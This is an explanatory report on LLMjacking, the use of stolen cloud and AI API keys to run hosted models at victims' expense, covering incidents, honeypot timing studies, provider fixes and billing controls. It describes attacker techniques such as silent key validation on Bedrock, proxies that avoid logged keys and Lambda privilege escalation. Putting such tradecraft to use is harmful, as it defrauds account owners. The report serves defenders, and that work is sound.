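# Defenses and provider responses to LLMjacking and the theft of AI service credentials

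## What is LLMjacking, and how quickly is a leaked key used?

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run a hosted AI model without authorization, while the victim pays for it. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and customers reach it over the internet. Most of the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots and coding assistants work this way. The security company Sysdig coined the word in May 2024, modeling it on cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. An LLMjacker needs only a working key and doesn't have to defeat the model's safeguards or stay hidden inside the victim's network.

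### Keys, tokens and the bill

A program that uses a hosted model sends an API key with each request. The key is a long secret string that identifies an account, and the provider bills that account for running the model. The key is a bearer token, meaning that it works for whoever holds it, with no further proof of identity. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) compares it to a credit card number because anyone who has it can spend on the account.

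Providers usually bill by the token, a chunk of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), the Sysdig post that introduced the term, lists spring 2024 prices for Anthropic's Claude 2 on Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for hosted models: $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens. At those prices, a one-line request that returned a 300-token story cost less than a cent. Large bills come from large numbers of requests, which a script can send all night.

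Many companies access models through a cloud account instead of buying from the model's developer, so their credential is a cloud identity. Anyone who has both parts of an AWS access key, the ID and the secret, can do whatever the account's identity and access management system (IAM) permits that identity to do. If the permissions cover Bedrock, that person can charge model use to the account, not just storage or servers, even if the owner never intended the key for that use.

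Stolen access is easy to resell because it is the same product as purchased access and has a list price. The reseller sets up a reverse proxy, a server that accepts customers' requests, attaches a stolen key to each one and forwards it to the provider. Customers never see the keys. If a victim disables one, the reseller can switch to another stolen key. Since the reseller doesn't pay for the tokens, almost any price leaves a profit.

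### From one Laravel server to a resale market

The case Brucato described began on a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building web applications. The attackers took cloud credentials from the server, entered the victim's cloud account and tried to run Claude there. Sysdig's researchers also identified the attackers' tools, including a script for checking credentials against ten AI services, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure and the voice generator ElevenLabs.

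The checking cost the attackers nothing and left little trace. On Bedrock, they requested an answer with an invalid maximum length of minus one token. The request returned an error about the length if the key had access to the model, and would have returned a permission error if it did not, so the attackers could tell whether a key had access without generating any text. They also checked whether the account logged prompts and answers. OAI Reverse Proxy, the proxy software whose traces Sysdig found, avoids AWS keys with this logging switched on, and its documentation gives "privacy" as the reason.

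Brucato put the possible damage at more than $46,000 a day. Other vendors have repeated the number ever since, and it comes from list prices and quotas, not from a victim's bill. A quota is a limit on how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. For Claude 2 it stood at 500,000 tokens a minute, and the average of the input and output prices was $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. An attacker who used the whole quota around the clock in four AWS regions would have run up:

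500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

That maximum applied to one model at one time, and it soon rose. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that later in 2024 Sysdig saw attackers use stolen credentials to enable models that victims had left switched off. Sysdig estimated that the cost could exceed $100,000 a day for a more expensive model, Claude 3 Opus.

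In 2024, Sysdig inferred that access was being resold from the proxy software it found. By early 2026, researchers had identified a marketplace, silver.inc. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), a later Sysdig post, describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign whose operators sold access there and took payment by PayPal and in cryptocurrency. Honeypots, which are credentials or systems that researchers deliberately expose to observe attackers, recorded 35,000 attack sessions from the campaign between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. That count covers more than the use of stolen keys, because some of the campaign's targets were servers that required no credentials.

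### The trade in November 2026

The most detailed evidence on the LLMjacking business comes from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by its Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, its incident response business. Mandiant had handled several cases that year at banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's central finding of fraudulent charges "exceeding $100,000 in a single day", with totals at some organizations reaching $1 million before anyone revoked access.

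Google's researchers found that one set of criminals breaks in and collects keys, while another runs what Google calls LLM Mixers, gateways that pool the stolen access, meter it and sell it by subscription. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes one such service, Jet Night, which offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate plan cost between $100 and $250. An attacker who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs.

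That is about 17 calls a second at almost two dollars each, which suggests long inputs and expensive models. Jet Night would have needed around 16,000 monthly subscribers to pay for those eight hours at the victim's rates. Google concludes that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys, which seems right given these numbers. Jet Night has announced several outages on its Telegram channel, probably when victims discovered the theft and cut off access.

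In most of the cases, attackers got in with a stolen cloud credential and then used it to create more. A group that Google labels UNC6993 obtained a badly configured service account key (a service account is an identity for software instead of a person). The group used it to create more API keys and enable services in victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. The same group ran a fake sign-up portal where visitors pasted in data containing a live access token, which let the group bypass both the password and the second login factor. Another attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits, while checking the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed. Google calls this method "burn and rotate", according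 to Sugue (2026) in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*.

In several incidents, the victim had never used a hosted model. The attackers enabled Bedrock or Google's Gemini API themselves, as David notes, and ran up charges within minutes or hours. A company with no AI projects can still be a target if its cloud keys have enough permissions.

Google chose which cases to show. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, notes that the company gives no count of incidents or victims and no total loss, so none of the sums is an average. Some press coverage also goes beyond the evidence. TechRadar writes that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, while Google's researchers wrote of large spikes "in a matter of hours". Slow thefts can also be expensive. Duggan mentions that a key stolen from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems was used to run up about $600,000 in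 model charges over three weeks.

### Entro's leaked keys

How much a thief can spend depends partly on whether the thief or the owner reaches an exposed key first. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test of this by Entro, a company that sells tools for managing machine credentials. Entro's researchers created a few dedicated AWS environments with working access keys. They posted the keys in public GitHub repositories, on the text-sharing site Pastebin and in Reddit developer forums, all places where developers often leak keys by accident. They then recorded the time, source address, client software and AWS action of every attempt to use a key.

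The first attempt to use a leaked key came 17 minutes after the leak on average, and 9 minutes at the fastest. Most of the traffic carried the signatures of Python programs, which fits bots that crawl public sites and try whatever keys they find. Some requests carried a Firefox signature. Cabra attributes these to people working by hand, which may be right, but a script can send the same signature.

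The attackers gathered information before they tried to generate anything. One requested the account's cost and usage figures from AWS, presumably to learn its usual spending. Another made nine calls in a row to find out which models were available. Entro saw no use of GetCallerIdentity, the usual AWS command for checking whether a key works and whose it is. Cabra suspects that attackers avoid it because defenders watch for it. The attackers then made hundreds of attempts to invoke models, all of which failed because Entro had set the keys' permissions so that nobody could generate content at its expense.

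The experiment is good evidence that people hunt for exposed AWS keys and want them for AI models. The averages are weaker evidence, because Cabra does not say how many keys Entro leaked or how widely the times varied, and a chart of access times by type of site in the same post credits another source, Cybenari. Cabra also does not mention AWS's quarantine policy, a set of prohibitions that AWS attaches to an identity whose key it believes exposed. The policy may have changed what the attackers could do on some sites. The averages measure only the time to the first probe. Cabra gives no time for the first attempt to run a model, which is when a real victim would start to pay.

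The block on generation also limits what can be concluded from the hundreds of attempts. A script that is refused may simply try the next model, so the block itself could have caused some of the persistence. Nobody can tell whether the attackers wanted to generate ordinary code or illicit images like those the group Storm-2139 made with keys stolen from Microsoft's customers.

### Other clocks

Other researchers have timed different parts of the same process, and their figures are easy to confuse with Entro's. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) is a small study on a personal site. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a study for the cloud security company Wiz, follows keys from a real breach. *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) describes an intrusion that Sysdig observed in November 2025.

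| Source | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabra (Entro) | Entro posts a key in public | someone first tries the key | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| CyberDesserts | an attacker reads a key on a decoy server | someone first uses the key on AWS | 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh |
| Read and McCarthy (Wiz) | intruders reach the keys inside a breached vendor | someone first tests a key on a model | within 30 minutes |
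| Underhill (Sysdig) | an intruder has a stolen key | the intruder has administrator rights | under 10 minutes |

For five days in May 2026, the CyberDesserts study ran a server that looked like AI infrastructure. It held decoy AWS keys in places such as .env files, where applications keep settings and secrets, and each decoy raised an alert when anyone used it. In the first case, one machine tried 1,139 file paths in 19 seconds and found the keys. Between 28 and 48 seconds later, a second machine with different software used them on AWS. Four of the six fast cases took less than 90 seconds, which is too quick for a person to have done by hand. It is also too quick for the account's owner to notice, since AWS's audit log usually delivers entries 5 to 15 minutes after the event.

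Seven cases are too few to establish what is typical, and they have little to do with AI models. One attacker, whose steps the study lists, began by checking the key's identity with GetCallerIdentity, the command that Entro never saw, then checked file storage, email and notifications, and called no model. The study is better evidence of how attackers test stolen cloud keys in general. Compared with Entro's average, it suggests that attackers spend most of the 17 minutes finding a key and very little testing it, though the set-ups differ too much to subtract one time from the other. Taking the decoy server offline removed the exposed copies of its keys but did not disable them, and machines that had never visited the server were still testing one key at least 17 hours later.

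Sysdig's timing covers a later stage. The intruder in the November 2025 case found working AWS keys in publicly readable storage, and Underhill does not say how long they had been there. The keys belonged to an identity that could read much of the account and make limited use of Bedrock. It could also change the code of existing Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand, and one of those functions had far more privileges than it needed. Within minutes, after several tries, the intruder rewrote that function to create new keys for an administrator. With full control of the account, the intruder then ran Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Titan models through Bedrock and started a machine learning server costing about $32.77 an hour.

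Wiz has also run honeypots, and its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes what attackers look for once they are inside an AI system, though it gives no figure for the time between exposure and use. A favorite target is LiteLLM, a gateway that routes a company's requests to several model providers and so may hold keys for all of them. Some intruders read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory. On gateways that still had the default key, attackers asked the underlying model to state its name, which would tell them whether the access was worth stealing.

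Companies that host software for AI developers also hold many customers' keys, and at least nine of them disclosed security incidents in October 2026. Read and McCarthy traced two corporate keys to one of these breaches. The first unauthorized use of each key was a single test call from a home internet address, part of a one-minute sweep that tried stolen keys from several organizations. The call requested Claude Fable 5.1, failed, and fell back to Claude Opus 5.5, which worked. For days afterwards, the only unauthorized traffic was 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that the keys still worked.

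Real use of one key began four days after that first test. The attackers sent one call to each of a long list of models, and some hours later a script looked up the account's quotas. Bulk traffic began 22 seconds later. Over the next thirty hours, the attackers made about 800,000 calls to Bedrock, and roughly 90 percent succeeded. The key's permissions let them spread the load across AWS regions worldwide, so rate limits stopped only about 6 percent of calls. Before the breach, the key had been used mainly from the vendor's own servers, so a test call from a home internet address was already a sign of theft. If the owner had revoked the key during those four days, the bill would have been for a few hundred calls at most.

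## What did AWS, Microsoft, Google and the model developers change?

An owner who doesn't know that a key has leaked depends on the provider to act. AWS restricts a leaked key but leaves it active, while Anthropic disables it. Google has spent much of 2026 replacing a type of key that it once told developers to put on public web pages.

### AWS restricts the key and leaves its removal to the customer

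AWS searches public code repositories and other public places for its customers' access keys. When it finds one, it attaches a quarantine policy to the key's identity. AWS then opens a support case, posts a notice on the account's Health Dashboard and emails the account's security contact. The notice lists the key, the time of detection and, if known, where the key appeared. Customers can also feed these notices into their own systems and have a script remove the key before anyone reads the email.

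The customer still has to replace the key, delete the old one and check the account for anything an intruder has done. AWS doesn't disable the key because doing so would immediately stop any production systems that depend on it.

The quarantine policy is a list of about a hundred prohibited actions. In IAM a prohibition overrides any permission, so the policy restricts even an administrator's key. Many of the entries are things that thieves do to make money or to keep their access, such as starting servers, creating new users and keys, and changing the code of Lambda functions. AWS includes five Bedrock actions:

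| Prohibited action | What it does |
|---|---|
| InvokeModel | sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer |
| InvokeModelWithResponseStream | does the same, but returns the answer piece by piece |
| CreateModelInvocationJob | starts a batch job that runs many prompts |
| CreateFoundationModelAgreement | accepts the agreement for a model |
| PutFoundationModelEntitlement | requests access to a model for the account |

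The prohibitions on agreements and access requests matter because attackers often enable models that the victim never used.

AWS added the Bedrock actions about five months after Sysdig's first report on LLMjacking. In *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, written for Sysdig, Clark (2024) reports that MAMIP, a project that tracks changes to AWS's ready-made policies, detected about 29 new prohibitions on 2 October 2024. All five Bedrock actions had appeared in attacks Sysdig described. Several of the other prohibited actions had been used in cryptomining campaigns on lesser-known AWS services, or by thieves who sent spam through AWS's email service. AWS seems to extend the list as it learns what thieves do, so a new kind of abuse can work for months before the policy covers it.

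The policy's current list would have hindered the intruder in Sysdig's November 2025 case, who got administrator rights by rewriting a Lambda function. It would not have stopped the reconnaissance Entro recorded, because the policy still allows a thief to list the available models and look up the account's spending.

AWS describes the policy as a way to limit fraud without affecting existing resources. The resources themselves are unaffected, but the policy also blocks reading files from S3, AWS's storage service, so a program that uses the leaked key to read those files or call Bedrock will stop working. For a company whose product runs on Bedrock, quarantine interrupts the service almost as much as disabling the key would. The policy also prevents the quarantined identity from deleting its own keys, so an administrator has to delete them from a different identity.

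Quarantine depends on AWS noticing the leak, as Clark points out. AWS's description of the process doesn't include how long quarantine takes after a key is exposed, and Entro's fastest visitor arrived after nine minutes. Keys stolen from a private server or a breached vendor may never appear in public. In the vendor breach that Read and McCarthy traced, most of the thieves' Bedrock calls succeeded, which could not have happened if the keys had been quarantined.

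### A new AWS key made for Bedrock

In 2025, AWS introduced long-term Bedrock API keys, which it presented as an easier way to get started with AI. Each key is a single string that a developer can paste into a program, and it suits an LLMjacker better than an ordinary access key does.

Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* explains how Bedrock API keys differ from the older AWS access keys. With an access key, a program uses the secret half to sign each request and never sends the secret itself. A Bedrock API key is a bearer token sent in every request, so any log that records the full request headers captures a working credential.

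When a developer creates one of these keys in AWS's web console, AWS also creates an IAM user for it. That user receives more than half of all Bedrock permissions, although most programs only need to run models. The permissions include deleting guardrails, the filters that customers place on a model's inputs and outputs. The developer can give the key an expiry date or let it last indefinitely, and since September 2025 administrators have been able to set rules on its lifetime.

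Every long-term key begins with the letters ABSK, and much of what follows decodes to the user name and the account number. The format lets a scanner recognize leaked keys with few false alarms. A thief can run the same search and know without testing that a key is for an AI service.

Wiz's researchers found these keys in public GitHub repositories within two weeks of the launch. AWS's scanning did not yet recognize them, so a leaked key did not trigger a quarantine. Wiz recommended adding them to GitHub's secret scanning partner program, in which GitHub searches public code for strings that match a provider's key format and alerts the provider. AWS had added them by 1 August 2025. When a key is exposed, AWS now attaches the quarantine policy to the key's IAM user and tells the customer which repository, commit and file contained the key. AWS also searched for keys that developers had committed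 earlier and quarantined those it found.

Quarantine works well on this type of key because the key works only in Bedrock, and the policy blocks running models there. The notification may be less reliable. Wiz says the email goes to the address of the root account (the original owner login), while AWS says it goes to the security contact. Companies often leave one of those mailboxes unread, so both are worth checking.

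AWS also offers a short-term key, which a program generates on the developer's own machine. AWS's audit log does not record the key's creation, and an investigator can see the key only after someone has used it.

### How Google's public keys became Gemini keys

Google's main problem was API keys that developers had published on its instructions. For over a decade, Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps and Firebase, its app-building toolkit, were not secrets. Developers pasted them into web pages, where any visitor could read them. These keys begin with AIza and identify the project to bill. When Google launched the Gemini API to run its Gemini models, the API accepted keys of the same type.

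In February 2026, Leon explained the consequences in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, written for the company Truffle Security. If a developer put a Maps key on a website and a colleague enabled the Gemini API in the same project three years later, the key then worked for Gemini too, and Google warned nobody. New keys also worked by default with every service enabled in the project. Anyone who copied such a key from the page could run models at the owner's expense, use up the owner's quota and read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini.

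Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys with access to Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers used it to get a list of models from Gemini.

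The real number was probably higher, because Common Crawl covers only part of the web and doesn't include mobile app code. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that the security firm Quokka found more than 35,000 different Google keys in a scan of 250,000 apps, but not how many of them worked with Gemini.

Truffle Security reported the flaw on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behavior was intended. The researchers then sent examples from Google's own websites. On 2 December, Google reclassified the report as a bug and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December, it had begun blocking exposed keys from Gemini and had promised to fix the underlying cause before Truffle Security's 90-day disclosure deadline. When the deadline passed on 19 February 2026, Leon had still not seen that fix.

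Google's first answer was defensible in the narrow sense that the system worked as designed. But a customer who followed Google's instructions for Maps had no reason to expect an AI bill, and only Google could see both parts of the problem.

### Google's repairs

Google now blocks keys that it knows have leaked from using Gemini by default. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* gives the error message that a program receives, "Your API key was reported as leaked", and directs customers with unexpected charges to billing support. Blocking works only for leaks that Google has found, so the company also changed which keys Gemini accepts:

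- From 7 May 2026, Gemini blocked unrestricted keys that had been dormant for a long time. An unrestricted key is one whose owner has never limited it to particular services.
- From 28 May, every new key created in AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, was an "auth key".
- From 19 June, Google rejected all unrestricted keys on Gemini.
- By September, Google planned to reject every standard key, restricted or not.

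An auth key belongs to a service account and by default works only with Gemini. Google also promises to disable leaked auth keys quickly once it detects them. The change separates public identifiers from secret credentials, which addresses Truffle Security's main complaint. But an auth key is still a bearer token, so a thief who copies one can use it until somebody notices.

The June change stopped old Maps keys from becoming Gemini keys without their owners' knowledge, but owners can still give a public key access to Gemini themselves. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026) describes how an AI coding agent, asked to add a Gemini feature, may reuse the Firebase key already in the app and add Gemini to the services it can access. The key is then public and can again be used to run up charges.

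The fixes came too late for some customers. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites complaints from three customers. By their own accounts, a developer was charged $82,000 within 48 hours, a small business in Canada was billed $10,000 and another developer was billed $1 million.

Google probably did not carry out the September step on schedule. On 7 September, its documentation still described the step as planned. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to those pages, shows that Google removed the notice on 26 September. If Google had removed it because the change had taken effect, the page should have told developers that standard keys no longer worked. An Abbi Labs guide last updated on 29 November summarizes Google's page. It lists only unrestricted standard keys as rejected and tells developers that restricting a key can restore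 access, which would be wrong if Gemini rejected all standard keys.

Google's release notes list no such change up to 13 October, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts the entries from 27 October to 3 December, lists none either. This doesn't settle the matter, because the release notes also omitted the key changes of May and June. Compatibility may partly explain any delay. In the Google forum thread *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration*, a customer asks for the old format back, and Google's staff invite reports of software that doesn't work with auth keys, which begin with AQ.

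Google has also made it easier to build apps that contain no Gemini key. Android apps built in AI Studio have called Gemini through Firebase since late October 2026, according to Firerun's *Google AI Studio Now Wires App Check Into Android Gemini Apps* (2026). AI Studio automatically sets up App Check, which tests whether requests come from the genuine app. For production systems on its enterprise platform, Google Cloud recommends application default credentials, which let a program use the identity of the environment it runs in.

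### Deleted keys that kept working

Google's standard keys kept working for several minutes after deletion, the step that owners usually take when they discover a theft and assume will end the danger. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, a study for the security company Aikido, Leon (2026) created and deleted a key in each of ten trials, then sent three to five requests a second until Google had rejected every request for several minutes.

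The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. Deletions did not reach all of Google's servers at the same time, so some accepted a key that others had already rejected. One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another. Meanwhile, the console no longer showed the key, and its deletion message said that nobody could use it anymore.

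At the rate of the Jet Night theft, roughly $2,000 a minute, a delay of 16 more minutes would cost about $33,000 if every request succeeded. The cost would be lower because a growing share of requests fails, but a thief could also send far more than the five requests a second that Leon allowed himself.

Google's newer credentials stopped working much sooner after deletion, auth keys in about one minute and service account keys in about five seconds. This suggests that Google could make standard keys fail faster too. Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix", then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a highest-priority bug. Leon advises owners to allow 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and to watch the key's usage meanwhile. The delay with standard keys also gives customers a reason to move to auth keys, even if Google never forces them to.

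### Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft lets customers use Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models, without API keys. A program running on Azure can use a managed identity, for which Azure issues short-lived tokens, so the developer has no permanent secret to store or leak. Once every program that uses an Azure OpenAI resource has switched to this method, the customer can turn off key access to the resource, which makes any stolen key for it useless.

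These measures protect only the customers who adopt them. As of 2025, Azure OpenAI still accepted keys by default, and Storm-2139, the group Microsoft sued, had used stolen keys. Microsoft's security monitoring product, Defender for Cloud, can also alert customers to suspicious activity in their AI services, such as requests from a suspicious internet address, but the customer has to enable the alerts and someone has to respond to them.

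OpenAI and Anthropic take part in GitHub's secret scanning program. When GitHub reports a Claude key in a public repository, Anthropic deactivates it and emails the owner. OpenAI warns customers that it may disable a key it finds in public. Deciding to disable a leaked key is easier for these companies than for AWS, because their keys work only with their own AI services, while one AWS key may control a customer's storage, servers and email. Deactivation can still take down the customer's AI product without notice, but it also cuts off the thief immediately.

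OpenAI also lets customers restrict a key to certain functions within one project, and Anthropic ties its keys to workspaces, which separate use by team or product. These limits keep a thief away from other projects and from functions the key doesn't need. They don't prevent LLMjacking with a key meant for running models, because the thief needs the same permission as the owner.

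## Which controls limit the damage, and what does each miss?

Providers can act only on the leaks they find, so customers need their own controls. The earliest is secret scanning, which companies can run on their code and websites to try to find exposed keys before thieves do.

### Keys on live websites

Most scanners search code repositories, but *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined finished websites. The researchers ran an open-source scanner over the landing pages of about 10 million sites, using the September 2025 crawl from HTTP Archive, a project that loads popular sites and stores the files they send. The scanner flagged about two million strings that looked like keys for 14 services. The researchers tested them with harmless requests and found that 1,748 still worked, including 283 for AWS and 181 for OpenAI.

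Those numbers are a minimum, and they measure leaks in general more than LLMjacking. The 14 services did not include Anthropic or Gemini. For AWS, the researchers checked only that a key worked, so some of the 283 may have had no access to Bedrock.

JavaScript files accounted for 84 percent of the exposures, and 62 percent of the JavaScript exposures were in bundles. A bundle is a file that a build tool assembles from a site's scripts before publication. Careful developers store keys in environment variables, which a program reads from the machine it runs on, instead of in source code. A misconfigured build tool can copy those variables into the bundle, and then every visitor's browser downloads the key. One site owner told the researchers that a plug-in had copied all the variables, even private ones that the browser code never used.

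A repository scan misses a leak like that because the key first appears in the finished bundle. Such a scan might still have caught some of the 62 percent, since a key typed directly into the source code also ends up in the bundle, and the researchers did not compare the bundles with their source code. They advise scanning the bundle too and stopping the release if it contains a key. That won't help when developers work around the scanner, as one respondent did by scrambling the site's keys so that scanning tools wouldn't flag them.

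The researchers looked for the same keys in older crawls and found that they had been exposed for 12 months on average and for as long as five years. The average is skewed toward neglected keys because the sample excluded keys that their owners had already revoked. Even so, a scan that finds a key after several months is very late, because attackers tried Entro's leaked keys within minutes.

### Removal without revocation

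Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the exposed keys. They then checked every day for two weeks, and once more about six months later, whether each key was still on the website and whether it still worked.

| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Working keys | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

In two weeks, the number of exposures fell by 50 percent, but the number of working keys fell by only 26 percent. The starting totals differ, probably because three services blocked the researchers' tests. The warning emails probably caused most of the drop in exposures, since owners who weren't warned removed only about 10 percent a month.

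Many owners had deleted the key from the page but left it active. Deleting it doesn't stop a thief who has already copied it, and cached or archived copies of the page may still contain it. Exposures of OpenAI keys fell the most, by 71 percent, but many of the removed keys still worked. Owners of AWS keys revoked 55 percent of them. Exposures later rose as sites republished keys they had removed, which the researchers say was probably accidental.

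Some owners may not have known the difference between removing a key and revoking it. Others may have hesitated because revoking a key breaks every program that still uses it. AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* explains that an owner can deactivate, reset or delete a long-term Bedrock key. Deactivation is a reversible first step, since the owner can reactivate the key later. Deletion leaves behind the IAM user that AWS created for the key.

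To disable a short-term key, the owner has to block the identity that generated it or invalidate the login session behind it. AWS's sample policy for blocking an identity denies the use of API keys at Bedrock's main endpoint, the address to which programs send requests, but not at a second endpoint called Mantle. In *Control permissions for generating and using Amazon Bedrock API keys*, AWS tells administrators to deny key use at both endpoints. An owner who copies the sample policy in an emergency may leave the thief with access through Mantle.

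### Least privilege and short-lived keys

Least privilege means giving each credential only the permissions its task needs, so that a thief who gets the key can do less with it. In September 2025, AWS (2025) added three condition keys for Bedrock. Despite the name, a condition key is not a credential. It is a property of a request that an IAM rule can test:

- ServiceSpecificCredentialServiceName is the service that a new key is for. A company can let developers create keys for Bedrock and for nothing else.
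- ServiceSpecificCredentialAgeDays is the lifetime of a new long-term key. A rule might allow only keys that expire within 90 days.
- BearerTokenType shows whether a request comes with a short-term or a long-term key. A company can use it to refuse all long-term keys.

Blocking long-term keys protects most against theft, because short-term keys expire within 12 hours. That still leaves enough time for a theft like Jet Night's, which took less than eight hours. A 90-day limit on key lifetimes helps mainly with old, forgotten keys, and it applies only when someone creates a key, so existing keys keep their original lifetimes. Administrators can stop an identity from using short-term keys but not from generating them.

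These conditions do not restrict ordinary AWS access keys, like those the intruder found in Sysdig's November 2025 case. A company can limit those keys with service control policies, which set the maximum permissions for users and roles across its AWS organization. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* recommends limiting Bedrock to the identities that need it and gives a sample policy that denies access to one model.

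Organization-wide denial is most useful in accounts with no AI projects, where attackers often enable models themselves. It also applies to administrators inside those accounts, so it would have stopped the intruder in the Sysdig case from running any model the company didn't need. A list of forbidden models goes out of date when AWS adds new ones, so it is safer to deny everything except an approved list, though a thief can still run the approved models.

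### What the logs record

A victim may need two kinds of AWS log. CloudTrail, the audit log, records which identity called which model and when. Model invocation logging records the prompts and responses.

CloudTrail's event history goes back 90 days, so a company that wants to keep records longer has to set up a separate trail. CloudTrail classes model calls as read-only because they change nothing in the account, so investigators who search only for changes can miss the theft.

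Bedrock's model invocation logging is off until the customer configures it. AWS notes that thieves who start using Bedrock in an account that has never used it rarely turn logging on. Without these logs, the victim can show from CloudTrail that a stolen identity ran a model, but not what the thief generated. Logging may put off some thieves, since the proxy software Sysdig found avoids keys that have logging turned on. But it also stores the company's own prompts, which may be confidential and need protection.

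Neither log blocks requests. At Jet Night's rate, CloudTrail's usual delay of 5 to 15 minutes would cost the victim $10,000 to $30,000, and someone would still have to read the entries. AWS customers can shorten that step by setting CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, to detect particular calls and respond automatically. This can stop a thief at night, but a false alarm will also cut off a legitimate program.

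GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, looks for unusual behavior and has detections for abuse of AI models. AWS's description of these detections gives no figures for how often or how quickly they work. Bulk theft should be easy to spot in an account that has never used Bedrock, but the few daily test calls that Read and McCarthy traced might not stand out in a busy account.

Thieves sometimes ask AWS to raise the victim's quota, which is a more specific warning sign. CloudTrail records these requests as RequestServiceQuotaIncrease, and most companies make them rarely enough to check each one. But this check misses thieves who already have enough quota, like the attackers in Read and McCarthy's case.

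### Why a budget alert is not a cap

A quota limits how fast a thief can spend but not how much they spend in total. In the Google forum thread *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a customer reports more than a billion unauthorized requests over about a month. Rate limits rejected 99 percent of them, and the remaining 1 percent cost $6,909.

A budget alert sends a message when recorded costs pass a chosen amount, but it doesn't limit spending, and recorded costs can be hours behind real ones. In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a developer posting as zanbezi had set an alert at €80. The developer's company had used an old Firebase project only for user logins, then enabled Firebase's AI feature to add a small text generator. The project's browser key had no restrictions, and automated Gemini traffic began overnight, soon after the change.

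The €80 alert and a second alert for unusual costs both arrived a few hours late. Charges had reached about €28,000 by the time the company reacted. The final total was more than €54,000, and the developer attributes the increase to delayed cost reporting. This is the customer's account, but a Google employee who replied in the thread did not dispute it and pointed to Google's new spending caps.

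Google had announced those caps on 16 March 2026. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) describes a monthly cap that customers can set for each project and another that Google sets for the whole billing account. Google's *Billing* lists the account caps as $250 a month for the first paid tier, $2,000 for the second and $20,000 to $100,000 or more for the third. Both kinds of cap can take about ten minutes to take effect because of delays in processing billing data, and customers pay for any usage in the meantime.

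Those ten minutes cost far less than a night without a cap. If the thief spends at a constant rate, the extra charge in the €54,000 case and in the Jet Night case would be:

€54,000 ÷ (13 × 60 minutes) ≈ €69 a minute, or about €690 in ten minutes

$1,000,000 ÷ (8 × 60 minutes) ≈ $2,080 a minute, or about $20,800 in ten minutes

Any overrun is added to the capped amount. With a $250 cap, the €54,000 bill would have been under €1,000. A customer on the third tier could lose $20,000 to $100,000 before the ten minutes began, so a low project cap protects a large customer much more than Google's account cap does.

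The constant rate is a simplification, since bulk traffic can begin suddenly. If most of the spending comes in a burst, the loss during the delay will be several times higher than the loss calculated from the average rate. Batch jobs and long agent sessions can also push spending past a project cap.

### When the cap moves or doesn't apply

Google automatically raises an account's spending cap as the customer pays more, and charges from a theft can trigger the increase. Tom's Hardware reports that a customer named Davies had a $2,000 cap when attackers found an app he had published months earlier, which attached its Gemini key to every request they sent. Once the attack pushed charges past $1,000, the account moved to the next tier, and its cap rose to between $20,000 and $100,000. The budget alert reached Davies the next morning, after A$10,000 in charges. Another A$15,000 followed while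 Davies was talking to support.

Customers can avoid this by setting a project cap, which stays at the amount they choose. They can also prepay for Gemini, as Google has required of many new customers since March 2026. When the credit runs out, every Gemini key on the account stops working after a small overrun. Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, describes prepaid credit without automatic top-up as effectively a hard cap. Automatic reloading removes that cap unless the customer also limits the monthly total.

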